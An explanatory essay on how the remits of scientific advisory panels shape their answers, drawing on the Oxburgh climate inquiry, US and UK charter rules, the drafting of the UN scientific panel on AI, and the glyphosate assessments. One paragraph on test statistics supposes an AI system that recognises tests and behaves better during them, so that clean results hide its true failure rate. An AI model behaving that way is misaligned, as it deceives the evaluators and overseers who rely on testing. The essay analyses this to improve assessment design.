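# How the remits of scientific advisory panels are written, and how to charter AI safety review panels

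## What a remit is and what a charter contains

A scientific advisory panel is a group of experts that a government, assembly, agency or company sets up to advise it on technical questions. The *commissioning body* is the organization that sets up the panel and receives its advice. The *charter* is the document that establishes the panel. British departments usually call it "terms of reference", and the US National Academies call it a "statement of task". The charter defines the panel's *remit*, which is the set of questions it must or may answer. Such panels have advised on climate, food and public health for decades, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created one for artificial intelligence.

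A panel can fulfil its remit and still disappoint people who wanted a different question answered. In November 2009, hacked e-mails from the Climatic Research Unit, a small group at the University of East Anglia that reconstructs past temperatures, led to accusations that its researchers had manipulated data. The university asked seven scientists under Lord Oxburgh to look into the unit's work. Their *Report of the International Panel*, submitted in April 2010, found no evidence of deliberate malpractice. The panel's task was to judge whether the unit's published conclusions were an honest and scientifically justified reading of the data, and it wrote in the second paragraph that it was not concerned with whether they were correct.

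Nine months later Graham Stringer, a member of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, proposed a passage declaring that three investigations had left no clear understanding of whether the unit's science was compromised. The committee did not adopt it, according to Times Higher Education's *Climategate inquiries criticised* (2011). In a report summarised in UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011), the MPs instead concluded that the panel's scope appeared to have changed from the integrity of the science to the integrity of the scientists, and that the change had caused confusion. The evidence that nobody had asked the panel about correctness is therefore mainly the panel's own account.

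A *contested technical question* is a question of fact or prediction on which competent experts disagree and whose answer affects strong interests. One example in 2010 was how reliably tree rings record past temperatures. Most arguments over remits concern such questions.

People easily confuse complaints about a panel's remit with complaints about its membership, legal authority or funding. Stringer's objection that the university had kept reputable critics of the unit off its panels was about membership. His objection that the Oxburgh panel had not looked into the unit's work for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was about remit, and adding a critic to the panel would not have changed the question it was given. Legal authority determines whether anyone has to hand over documents or act on the advice, and a panel with a very wide remit may have none. Funding can narrow a remit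 in practice even when the wording stays the same. The Oxburgh panel spent about fifteen person-days at the university, which was hardly enough to rework a global temperature record even if someone had asked for that.

### The clauses of a charter

Short charters are the easiest to analyse. In May 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published one, *Terms of reference for the Growing Up in the Online World* (2026), for a panel of outside academics on children's lives online. The table checks it against ten kinds of clause.

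| Clause | What it controls | In the charter from DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | What the panel looks at, including whether it studies a hazard (a capacity to harm) or a risk (the likelihood and size of harm) | Evidence on the impacts of social media, gaming and AI chatbots, and on the proposals in a government consultation |
| Verb | How far the panel moves from evidence towards a decision | Advise, review, interpret, scrutinise, recommend |
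| Exclusions | What the panel must leave alone | No subject; but the panel may not set policy or publish independent reports |
| Evidence rule | What counts as admissible evidence | None, beyond an instruction to review "emerging data, including its limitations" |
| Access clause | Which data, people, sites or systems the panel may inspect | DSIT supplies evidence, modelling and drafts; the panel may request more |
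| Form of output | Who gets to read the advice, and in what shape | Internal notes and annotated drafts, confidential by default |
| Deadline | How deep the work can go, and whether it arrives before the decision | Four months, with a meeting each month |
| Self-referral | Whether the panel may take up a question that nobody has put to it | None |
| Amendment | Who can change the questions midway | A review after four months or sooner, with no procedure for changes |
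| Expiry | When the panel ends, and who can end it early | DSIT may stand it down, for instance when ministers change direction |

The verb deserves more attention than its length suggests. A panel that *reviews* a body of work judges how well others did it. One that *assesses* a subject has to form its own view of the state of knowledge, and one that *recommends* has to choose between courses of action. Many charters stop short of recommendation and keep the advice *non-prescriptive*, so that the panel sets out evidence relevant to policy without favouring a policy. DSIT went further and lets its panel recommend. Yet one of the panel's tasks is to scrutinise the department's "approach to presenting evidence", and an expert could carry out that task to the letter while believing that the department had collected the wrong evidence. (Other lines in the charter do let the panel point to missing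 evidence.)

An evidence rule can exclude a matter that the object clause covers. The Oxburgh panel concentrated on eleven peer-reviewed publications, chosen on the advice of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The unit agreed that they were a fair sample, and panel members could request other material and did. But the panel did not explain the selection, and Times Higher Education reported that the MPs thought this left the panel open to allegations that it had "purposely overlooked" parts of the science.

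Access clauses differ in whom they oblige. DSIT's panel "may request" further information, but the charter does not oblige anyone to provide it. The charter also gives the panel no right to inspect the data or systems of the platforms children use, although the panel must advise on how those platforms affect children.

Drafters leave the self-referral clause vague more often than any other. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found it unclear whether the UN panel sets its own agenda. Panels without that power sometimes comment on matters outside their remit anyway, and acknowledge that they are doing so. The Oxburgh panel remarked that charging for government data sets was impeding research, but conceded that the subject was not its immediate concern. Such a remark is easy to make, but it is no substitute for an inquiry, because nobody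 gathered evidence on the point or had to reply.

### The rules in the United States

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most outside panels that advise the US executive branch. Its text is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. A committee may not meet or take any action before the filing of its charter, which must contain ten items:

- the committee's official name
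- its objectives and the scope of its activity
- the time it needs
- the agency or official it reports to
- the agency that supports it
- its duties
- its estimated yearly cost
- the number and frequency of its meetings
- a termination date, if that is less than two years off
- the date of filing

The regulations under the Act, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), add the legal authority for the committee, its membership and its subcommittees, for a total of thirteen items.

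Only two of the thirteen items, the scope and the duties, bear directly on the questions the panel will answer. An agency can comply with a charter that has no evidence rule, no access clause and no provision for self-referral. The Act leaves little room for self-referral anyway, because a federal officer must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it in the public interest. The officer also approves the agenda of every committee except those that advise the President.

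The Act also requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced. Agencies should consider whom the committee's recommendations might affect and which kinds of expertise or perspective the work needs. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system, used to require a written plan for achieving balance on committees that agencies chose to create, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) described in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. GSA dropped that requirement in December 2025 through its *Federal Management Regulation* (2025), a rule that cut back many federal regulations to fit the administration's deregulatory priorities. The duty of balance remains, but it covers only membership, so a balanced committee can still be given a question too narrow to be useful.

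Some newer requirements bear more directly on the remit. An agency that wants to set up its own committee must certify that the committee is essential to its business and that no other source in the federal government can supply the advice. GSA's *Preparing Federal Advisory Committee Charters*, last updated in March 2026, also requires the agency to cite the specific administration priority that the committee meets. It is therefore harder to charter a committee on a question that fits no current priority, however strong the scientific case for asking it.

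Committees end automatically after two years unless a statute sets another term or the President or agency head renews them. The agency head can close an agency's own committee earlier if they decide it has finished its work or stopped doing it. The agency head can also amend the charter, and the agency must publish the change. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the committee's members no role in that decision. The National Academies are exempt from most of these rules, provided no federal agency or officer manages or controls the committee whose advice the government uses. Whether the Act covers a group can be disputed in court, as it was for the Climate Working Group that the US Department of Energy convened in 2025.

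### The rules in the United Kingdom

British practice is based on guidance. The UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) covers any committee that assesses or advises on data from a scientific field, whatever its structure. Departments should apply it where possible, and when they cannot, the committee's secretariat should record why. The "sponsoring organisation", the code's term for the commissioning body, sets the terms of reference for most committees. A committee that dislikes its terms can raise the matter with the sponsor but has little other power over them.

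An annex to the code lists what terms of reference may cover, including purpose, key tasks, the scope of subjects, reporting lines, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The list has no entry for exclusions, admissible evidence or access. The body of the code covers some of this for all committees. Committees "should play a role in setting their own agenda" and should ask for new research where information is lacking. If a department withholds information, the secretariat should tell the chair why, and the committee may include the refusal in its published reports. These provisions don't give committees the power to compel anything, but a chair can cite them to a reluctant official. The US list of charter contents contains nothing similar for a chair to cite.

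The code notes that terms of reference can be broad enough to leave room for interpretation, and that members may end up advising on developments nobody foresaw. It recommends periodic review to address this, but one passage suggests a review at least every three years and another at least once a year.

DSIT's panel on children's lives online seems to fall within the code's definition, though its charter does not cite the code. The UK Government expects committees to publish agendas, minutes and, normally, their final advice, but DSIT's panel works in confidence by default, and its charter does not explain why.

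One-off policy reviews, in which ministers ask an outsider to examine a problem and report back, have had even less guidance. Paxton and Rutter (2025), in *Reviewing reviews*, found none on when to set one up or how to run it. They advised reviewers to be clear at the start about what the scope includes and excludes. The Oxburgh panel took about one month, but Paxton and Rutter estimated that most reviews need at least six.

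### Questions that science can state but not answer

Clear drafting has limits, because some questions do not sort neatly into scientific and political. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and trans-science* (1972), called a question *trans-scientific* if people can state it in the language of science but science cannot answer it. One example was whether a very low dose of radiation raises the rate of mutation in mice. This is a question of fact, but the expected effect is so small that an experiment would need 195 million mice to detect it even at 60 per cent confidence, and far more at the levels scientists normally demand. More generally, no finite experiment can prove that something in the environment is completely harmless.

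Weinberg put the probability of extremely rare events in the same class. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor disaster by combining the failure rates of parts, but they have too few disasters to check the estimate against. The same problem applies to the chance that advanced AI leads to *loss of control*, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. That chance is even harder to estimate because there is no agreed list of parts whose failure rates could be combined.

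If a commissioning body tells its panel to keep to the science, the panel has to guess whether such questions count. If it answers them, it will rely largely on judgement, and opponents can accuse it of presenting opinion as a finding. If it leaves them out, ministers lose expert help on what may be the thing they most need to know, and a hasty reader may assume the panel found nothing to worry about. Weinberg later admitted that the border was fuzzy, but that does not help the person writing the charter.

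A letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, published in the same journal as Weinberg's article, separated questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet, and pointed out that Weinberg's examples mixed the two. If better data might settle a question in a few years, the charter can include it and set a date for the panel to return to it. If no experiment could ever settle it, the charter would do better to ask the panel to set out the range of expert estimates and explain why they differ than to ask it to determine an answer.

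### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The most widely used account of what makes people use a panel's answer comes from a 2003 paper by David Cash and colleagues on knowledge for sustainable development. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, they drew on more than 30 case studies and looked at the boundary between experts and decision-makers. People on the two sides often differ over what counts as reliable evidence or a fair procedure, and Cash and colleagues found that advice had influence where an institution or procedure deliberately bridged the gap.

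They held that advice must be credible, salient and legitimate at once. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines these qualities with the help of an earlier paper by the same group. Advice is credible if it meets scientific standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, salient if it is relevant to its users' needs, and legitimate if the process behind it was fair and unbiased and took account of the values and interests of the people concerned. Researchers have since applied the scheme directly to advisory panels. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses it under the labels quality, relevance and legitimacy.

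The scheme helps to explain why the Oxburgh report satisfied so few of the unit's critics. The panel's members were well qualified and read the papers closely, which made the report reasonably credible on the question of honesty. It had almost no salience for anyone who wanted to know whether the temperature record was right, because that question was outside the panel's remit. Its legitimacy suffered because the choice of papers was unexplained and the panel included no known critics, and better science would not have fixed either problem.

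Cash and colleagues also found that the three qualities are tightly coupled, so efforts to strengthen one usually weaken another. DSIT's panel sees draft policy while ministers can still change it, which helps salience. In return, its members work in confidence, so outsiders can check what they advised only if DSIT chooses to publish a summary.

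## How a remit is negotiated, from the drafts of the UN panel on AI

Most charters begin with a political promise to get expert advice on a subject, made before anyone has worked out which questions the experts should answer. In a government department, one official may then write the questions in a few weeks and send them to a minister for approval. When many governments commission a panel together, they usually appoint someone to draft the text. That person collects views, circulates an outline, turns it into a draft and keeps revising until nobody who could block the text still objects. After a cost estimate, the governments formally adopt the text. The panel often writes its own rules of procedure once it has met.

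These steps usually leave little public record, but the UN posted the successive drafts of the charter for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create the panel and a yearly meeting on AI policy, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The president of the General Assembly then appointed two co-facilitators to run the negotiation and write the drafts, Costa Rica's UN ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, and Spain's, Héctor José Gómez Hernández. Member states had more access to them than outside groups did, according to the official timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Member states had three consultations before the first full draft, five readings of that draft and three readings of its first revision. Companies, campaign groups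 and academics had one consultation, one information session and three weeks in February to send submissions, though several also commented on the first full draft that spring.

On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated a fourth revision as the final draft. They put it under silence procedure, which meant it would pass unless a member state objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A member state presumably objected, because a fifth revision exists. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) links to a copy of it with the date 1 August in the file name. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote.

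### The drafts side by side

The table compares seven texts. The earliest is an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which gathered ideas from the first consultations, with a warning that they were not necessarily proposed wording. The UN calls a first full text a "zero draft", and "rev" is short for revision. The entries for rev1 follow a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, titled *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Rev2, rev3 and rev4 share the title *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations). The last row is resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

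| Text | What the panel assesses | Research | Advice on policy | Military AI | Link to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks, with horizon scanning and early warnings | Draws on existing initiatives; may start "targeted research" on capacity-building gaps | Can inform policy decisions | No mention | None specified |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | "Undertaking analysis"; identifies capacity-building gaps and model biases | No wording | No mention | Assembly elects a 40-member Advisory Committee |
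| Rev1, 15 May | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Existing research | Policy-relevant | None in CADE's summary | A new Plenary on AI meets twice a year and gives input |
| Rev2, 4 June | As in rev1 | Existing research | Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive | A recital describes the Compact as non-military | One session a year with the Assembly |
| Rev3, 24 June | As in rev1 | Existing research | As in rev2 | The resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain | Up to two sessions a year |
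| Rev4, 17 July | As in rev1 | Existing research | As in rev2 | The panel's own activities are limited to the non-military domain | As in rev3, with the panel's co-chairs taking part |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As in rev1 | Existing research | As in rev2 | As in rev4 | As in rev4 |

Horizon scanning, early warnings and targeted research were the first functions to be cut from the draft remit. The elements paper included all three at the end of February, but the zero draft, nineteen days later, included none of them. The only consultation in between was with member states, on 14 March, so if anyone asked for the cut, it was probably a government. But the elements paper had never been agreed, and the co-facilitators may simply have preferred a shorter text.

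The zero draft still included capabilities among the things to assess, but rev1 did not. The elements paper was already inconsistent about them, listing capabilities in its introduction but only impact, risk and opportunity in the first paragraph of the mandate.

Rev1 added "existing research" and "policy-relevant", and rev2 added "non-prescriptive". CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) presents "non-prescriptive" as a clarification, and it may have been only that, since no earlier draft had asked the panel to recommend anything. For almost twelve weeks after 4 June, the only change to the sentence defining the panel's task was the addition of "evidence-based". Negotiators spent that time arguing about the panel's membership, its links to governments, and what the Dialogue should produce. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for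 AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), a planned resolution on AI governance shrank to a declaration and then to "common understandings".

Deleting a task from the drafts did not prohibit the panel from doing it. The panel can still summarise published forecasts, and it could hardly assess the risks of AI without discussing what AI systems can do. It would find it harder to give early warnings, because a warning is most useful before there is much research to synthesise. The panel's scope also depends heavily on what counts as "existing research". The resolution does not define the phrase or require peer review, so a company's published safety tests could qualify.

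The drafts also changed who would choose the panel's questions, a change that has received less attention than the loss of horizon scanning. The zero draft gave the panel's Expert Committee the power to "define research areas" and had the Dialogue's co-chairs pass on suggestions from participants. Rev1 kept the suggestions and let governments give input through the Plenary on AI. Rev2 contained none of these provisions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues found it unclear whether the panel sets its own agenda, and that ambiguity arose during the negotiation.

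### How the military limit grew

The zero draft did not mention military AI. Rev2 mentioned it only in a recital, an introductory paragraph of a resolution that normally gives background and does not instruct anyone. The recital described the Global Digital Compact as an agreement about "the non-military domain". In rev3, the recital instead described the resolution itself, which "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Rev4 extended this limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted that wording.

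The last step was a short change in rev4 that applied the limit on military AI to the panel's own activities. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the notable changes in rev4 but omits this one, although it mattered more for the remit than the others. If a resolution merely does not deal with military AI, its panel might still be free to mention the subject, but a limit on the panel's activities makes that freedom much harder to argue for.

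On 17 June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) objected that the recital could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications. The objection was premature, because the text still only described the Compact, but Rev4 made it fair. The resolution gives no guidance on a model that both a hospital and an army use, and leaves the panel to decide which dual-use systems its remit covers.

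The drafts do not make clear who asked for the limit. At the adoption meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), Russia's delegate drew attention to the recital and said the panel's activities should be "strictly limited" to non-military matters. The delegate argued that other bodies already deal with military AI, among them a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Russia plainly valued the clause but may not have proposed it, since other governments with military AI programmes had similar reasons to want it.

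### Who wanted what

The hardest argument was over how close governments should be to the panel. Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. He says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Countries of the Global North opposed any link that might let governments influence the panel.

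The drafts fit this account. Rev1 contained a strong version of the link, a Plenary on AI that would discuss the panel's work and elect half the members of the committee that appointed its experts. Rev2 removed the plenary. Global Partners Digital reported that by mid-June the Group of 77 and China were saying they could not support the text. Rev3, released a week later, provided for up to two sessions a year between the panel and the Assembly instead of one, and had a longer passage on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. These changes look like a concession to the bloc, which was large enough that it could have denied the co-facilitators consensus, but no published letter describes them as one.

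The G77 did not get the plenary restored. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), it joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it had given up its core priorities. Iran was blunter at the adoption meeting, regretting that the plenary mechanism and a central role for member states in nominations had been "largely disregarded".

The European Union said that its priority for the panel had always been scientific independence, and that it was not entirely satisfied with the text. The United Kingdom insisted that the limit of two members per nationality did not entitle any country to a seat or give governments a role in choosing members. The United States accepted the panel as a non-binding, independent scientific process, but dissociated itself from references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Argentina dissociated itself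 from the whole resolution. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote despite these disagreements, but in February 2026 it had to vote on the panel's members.

Governments found it easier to agree on protecting the panel from the influence of the technology industry, which pays for much AI research. Oweke describes wide support for this protection but doubts that it will work, since four of the forty members have their main jobs at large US technology firms.

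Governments also had some distrust of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donor money. They wanted the agencies to provide administrative help and stay out of the panel's substantive work. The zero draft named three UN bodies whose capacities would support the panel. Rev2 named none, and rev3 named a working group that spans the whole UN system.

### When a change matches a request

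Business groups asked for a narrower panel, and they got one of the limits they wanted when rev1, in May, confined the panel to existing research. In its clause-by-clause comments on the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) had asked for a clear statement that the panel "does not conduct new research". It wanted the panel to collate information from national AI safety institutes and bodies such as the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. CCIA (2025), a trade association for internet and computer companies, had proposed adding the words "building on existing research".

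The timing means industry could have written the evidence rule, but governments worried about cost or duplication could also have arrived at the same phrase on their own. The elements paper already described the panel as drawing on existing initiatives and research networks before either group commented on the zero draft, and the zero draft itself asked for an annual report "synthesizing key AI research trends".

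In their letter of 4 June, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), wrote that they had built rev2 from edits proposed by member states and from "bridging proposals", compromise wording meant to close the gaps between states. They did not mention companies or campaigners, but a business group could still have persuaded a government to propose its wording, and the drafts would look the same.

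CCIA wanted industry representatives on the panel and equal participation for governments and everyone else, but the resolution provides neither. It also omits the references to the OECD and the safety institutes that ICC requested. ICC wanted "model biases" removed from the panel's tasks too, and the phrase was gone by rev2. But both groups kept "capabilities" in the wording they proposed, so neither asked for the deletion that seems most relevant to AI safety.

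Another change to the drafts matched a request from campaigners. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) called for safeguards against both corporate capture and state dominance, and for members to keep disclosing their interests after nomination. The zero draft required disclosure only at nomination. Rev2 encouraged members to continue it after appointment, and rev3 made it compulsory. The evidence that the letter caused this change is about as strong as the evidence that ICC caused the other one, so readers who believe only one of the two explanations are probably relying on their opinion of the lobbyist.

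### The Oxford proposal

Another design was available while the zero draft was under discussion. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested writing four working groups into the charter, each with 15 to 20 experts. One would assess the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, including malfunction, malicious use and loss of control, and could propose thresholds for judging when a capability or risk was serious. The other three would cover AI's effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and its use for the Sustainable Development Goals. Each group would report twice a year, and its chair could decide to issue a special report on an urgent topic, which is a form of self-referral.

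A committee of independent experts would combine this work into an annual report, which a council of 40 member states would then approve. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, and two-thirds of the council (27 states if all 40 voted) could change the wording against the experts' wishes. Morse and colleagues took the idea of a council from the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. They rejected the consensus rule of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), partly because an annual report would leave little time to reach consensus.

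This design makes it hard to quietly drop a subject named in the charter. If the panel must have a group on capabilities and risks, and the group's definition includes loss of control, the panel would have to explain a report that ignored loss of control. But the design also means that 27 governments could rewrite a finding they disliked. A two-thirds threshold protects the text against one stubborn state, but protects it less when many governments share an interest in a milder conclusion.

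It was also unlikely to pass. The Plenary on AI in rev1 was much weaker than the proposed council, since its role was to discuss the panel's work and provide input, yet it lasted only twenty days. The final resolution made nearly the opposite trade. No government approves the panel's findings, but governments also did not commit themselves to wanting an answer on any particular risk.

### What the resolution left open

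The clearest power the panel kept is to issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", but a strict reader could take the wording from rev2 onwards to mean that briefs can appear only inside the annual report. In CADE's summary of rev1, the panel would issue assessments "including" one annual report, and thematic briefs as well. In the later drafts, the assessments "amount to" one annual report "including" the briefs.

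Oweke reads it more generously, as allowing the panel to publish briefs between annual reports, with less scientific scrutiny, to keep the public informed of new developments. When the panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, the United Nations similarly promised regular assessments and briefs "as AI evolves". If this reading is right, the briefs could partly replace the early warnings dropped in March 2025, though they would still have to rest on existing research.

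Working groups are optional. The zero draft had set out who would create them, chair them and assign their members. Rev2 did not mention them, and rev3 brought them back in a single line, which lets the panel set them up "as needed" and consult outside experts informally. The panel could therefore create a group on loss of control at any time, but it does not have to. At the adoption meeting, the United Kingdom looked to the groups for specialist knowledge. The panel will probably need it, because its forty members have to cover every civilian use of AI.

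The largest gap is in the rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides how experts prepare and approve reports and how the body handles conflicts of interest. Resolution 79/325 assigns this job to no one. Oweke expects it to fall to the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, and blames governments that could not agree on more and settled for a vague text. That verdict calls for some caution, because Oweke's side had wanted a link to governments and did not get it. But the UN Secretariat made a related point before the vote, telling the Assembly that it could not estimate the cost of much of the panel's work until the panel had determined its "format, scope, and modalities".

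The costs the Secretariat could estimate were $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that for the panel and the Dialogue together. Members' travel was extra and would depend on voluntary contributions. A panel with that budget would struggle to run its own tests of AI systems, even if its charter allowed them.

The charter also has no access clause, so companies and governments do not have to show the panel anything. Whoever writes the working rules will have to decide whether members may use unpublished data that a company offers them, and how reports should record disagreement among the experts. Those decisions could widen or narrow the remit as much as some of the phrases that diplomats spent months negotiating. The Assembly can revisit the terms of reference, and may decide whether to continue them, in its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

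## How the wording of a question shapes the answer

Two panels can study the same evidence, make no mistakes and still reach answers that seem contradictory, because their charters contain different questions. A drafter can change the likely answer by changing a few words of a remit, and may not realize it.

### Three answers from 300 clean tests

Suppose a developer tests a system 300 times and sees no failures, and that the tests are independent and representative of how people will use the system. The true failure rate could be zero, or too low for 300 tests to catch.

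Call the failure rate p. The chance that one test goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n tests all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, a statistician looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

With n = 300, p is 0.00994, or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of runs of 300 tests would have no failures. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same figure.

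| Question in the charter | Answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence that the system fails? | No | Nobody saw a failure |
| Can the panel rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100? | Yes, just | This takes 299 clean tests |
| Can the panel rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000? | No | This takes about 2,995 clean tests |

A newspaper could report the first answer as reassurance and the third as a warning, although the evidence is identical. The first answer is also the least informative. If the system failed once in 1,000 uses, 300 tests would still show no failures 74% of the time, and a million uses a day would produce about a thousand failures a day.

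The calculation doesn't hold if the system can recognise a test and behaves better when it does. Suppose it recognises a share d of the tests and never fails in those, but fails at rate q in the other tests and in ordinary use. The chance of failure in a test is then (1 − d) × q, and the 300 clean results limit only that product. If the system recognises 90% of tests, the upper bound on q rises from about 1% to about 10%. If it recognises all of them, clean tests put no bound on q, however many are run. In each case, a panel asked "is there evidence of failure?" would still answer no.

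### Four choices in the wording

Whether a panel is asked about hazard or risk determines what evidence can answer the question. A single failure under deliberately hostile conditions shows that a system can do harm, however rare those conditions are, but no number of passed tests shows that it can't. A question about risk requires more information, including how often the conditions arise and how many people they affect. WHO (2016) describes classifying a hazard as the first step in a risk assessment, which then considers doses and how people are exposed. A panel asked only about hazard stops after that first step, and readers may mistake its answer for the whole assessment.

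A charter also needs a default for when there is little evidence. After 30 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 9.5%, and there is no evidence of failure for a product that has never been tested. So a rule that approves a product unless the panel finds evidence of harm favours whoever tests least. The opposite rule, which rejects a product unless the panel can rule out harm, could block a harmless product forever, because no finite number of tests can prove that the failure rate is zero (one of the problems Weinberg called trans-scientific).

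A panel can report both that it found no evidence of harm and that it lacks the data to rule harm out. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessed the weedkiller glyphosate, and its experts agreed that there was no evidence of effects through the hormone system. But EFSA's *Conclusion on the peer review of the pesticide risk assessment* (2015) adds that a firm conclusion was not yet possible because the manufacturers had not submitted a set of screening studies. A panel asked only whether there was evidence of harm would have reported just the first finding.

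The threshold of concern determines how much testing a panel needs before it can answer yes. Moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 makes the testing ten times as long. The right threshold cannot be determined from the data, because it depends on how bad a failure would be, how many people would bear it and what they would get in return. If the charter asks whether a system is "acceptably safe" without giving a number, the panel has to choose one, and its members may choose different ones.

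The answer depends just as much on what the panel is asked to assess. Testing an AI system with its safeguards on shows little about how it behaves once someone removes them. For pesticides, the choice is usually between the active ingredient and the product people spray, which also contains other chemicals. US shops sell more than 750 products containing glyphosate. The dispute over whether glyphosate causes cancer involves all four choices.

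### Three assessments of glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient of Roundup, is the most heavily used herbicide in the world. Three international expert groups assessed it between March 2015 and May 2016.

The first was a working group of 17 experts from 11 countries at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency. Its remit was to identify hazards. IARC (2015) explained that its classification indicates how strong the evidence is that glyphosate can cause cancer, and that a person's probability of developing cancer also depends on exposure and the strength of the effect. The group used only publicly available evidence and considered pure glyphosate, commercial products containing it, and the main substance it breaks down into.

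The full assessment, IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), combined three ratings of the evidence: "sufficient" for cancer in animals, strong for damage to genetic material, and "limited" for cancer in humans. The human rating was based on a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Three studies that compared patients with healthy people, and adjusted for other pesticides, found odds ratios of 2.1, 1.85 and 1.51, where 1 means no association. Only the first was statistically distinguishable from 1. The Agricultural Health Study, which followed more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators, found 1.1.

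In August 2014 the European Commission gave EFSA a different task, to review glyphosate for the EU's decision on whether to renew its approval. A group of 24 manufacturers, represented by Monsanto Europe, supplied the dossier, and German regulators wrote the initial evaluation. In a second mandate in April 2015, the Commission asked EFSA to consider IARC's findings on glyphosate "or glyphosate-containing plant protection products" as part of its review of the active substance. EFSA still did not evaluate the products, explaining in a note that they were outside its remit and that evaluating them would require a specific mandate and more data (EFSA, 2015). According to EFSA's press release *Glyphosate*, all but one of the experts from EU member states agreed with the review's conclusion.

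The third group was the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, which advises on residues in food. It had last evaluated glyphosate in 2004. An expert task force, whose advice appears in *Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues*, recommended re-evaluating glyphosate because IARC and EFSA had identified studies that the meeting had not considered.

| | IARC, March 2015 | EFSA, November 2015 | FAO/WHO meeting, May 2016 |
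|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Identify cancer hazards | Advise whether glyphosate meets the EU's conditions for approval | Assess the health risks of residues in food |
| Evidence | Public studies only | Manufacturers' original study reports, and published studies | IARC's classification, many studies of genetic damage, and other toxicology |
| Object | Glyphosate, products and the main breakdown substance | The active substance | Glyphosate as people meet it in their diet |
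| Conclusion | "Probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A) | "Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans"; no classification as a carcinogen | "Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans exposed via the diet" |

### How much the remits explain

The usual explanation is that IARC assessed hazard and the others assessed risk. Lincoln Daily News carried a news report with this explanation of the difference between IARC and EFSA in November 2015, within days of EFSA's announcement.

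The experts at the FAO/WHO meeting found that glyphosate did not cause cancer in rats but could not rule out that it did in mice at very high doses. They could leave that possibility open and still conclude that the amounts people eat were unlikely to cause cancer. Their conclusion and IARC's can both be true.

The distinction between hazard and risk doesn't explain well why EFSA and IARC disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. EFSA applied the EU's rules for classifying chemicals, which are based on a UN system and define "limited" and "sufficient" evidence much as IARC does, so the two bodies answered nearly the same question. The confusion is understandable, since EFSA also assessed risk in the same review and proposed a limit on how much glyphosate a person can safely take in in a day.

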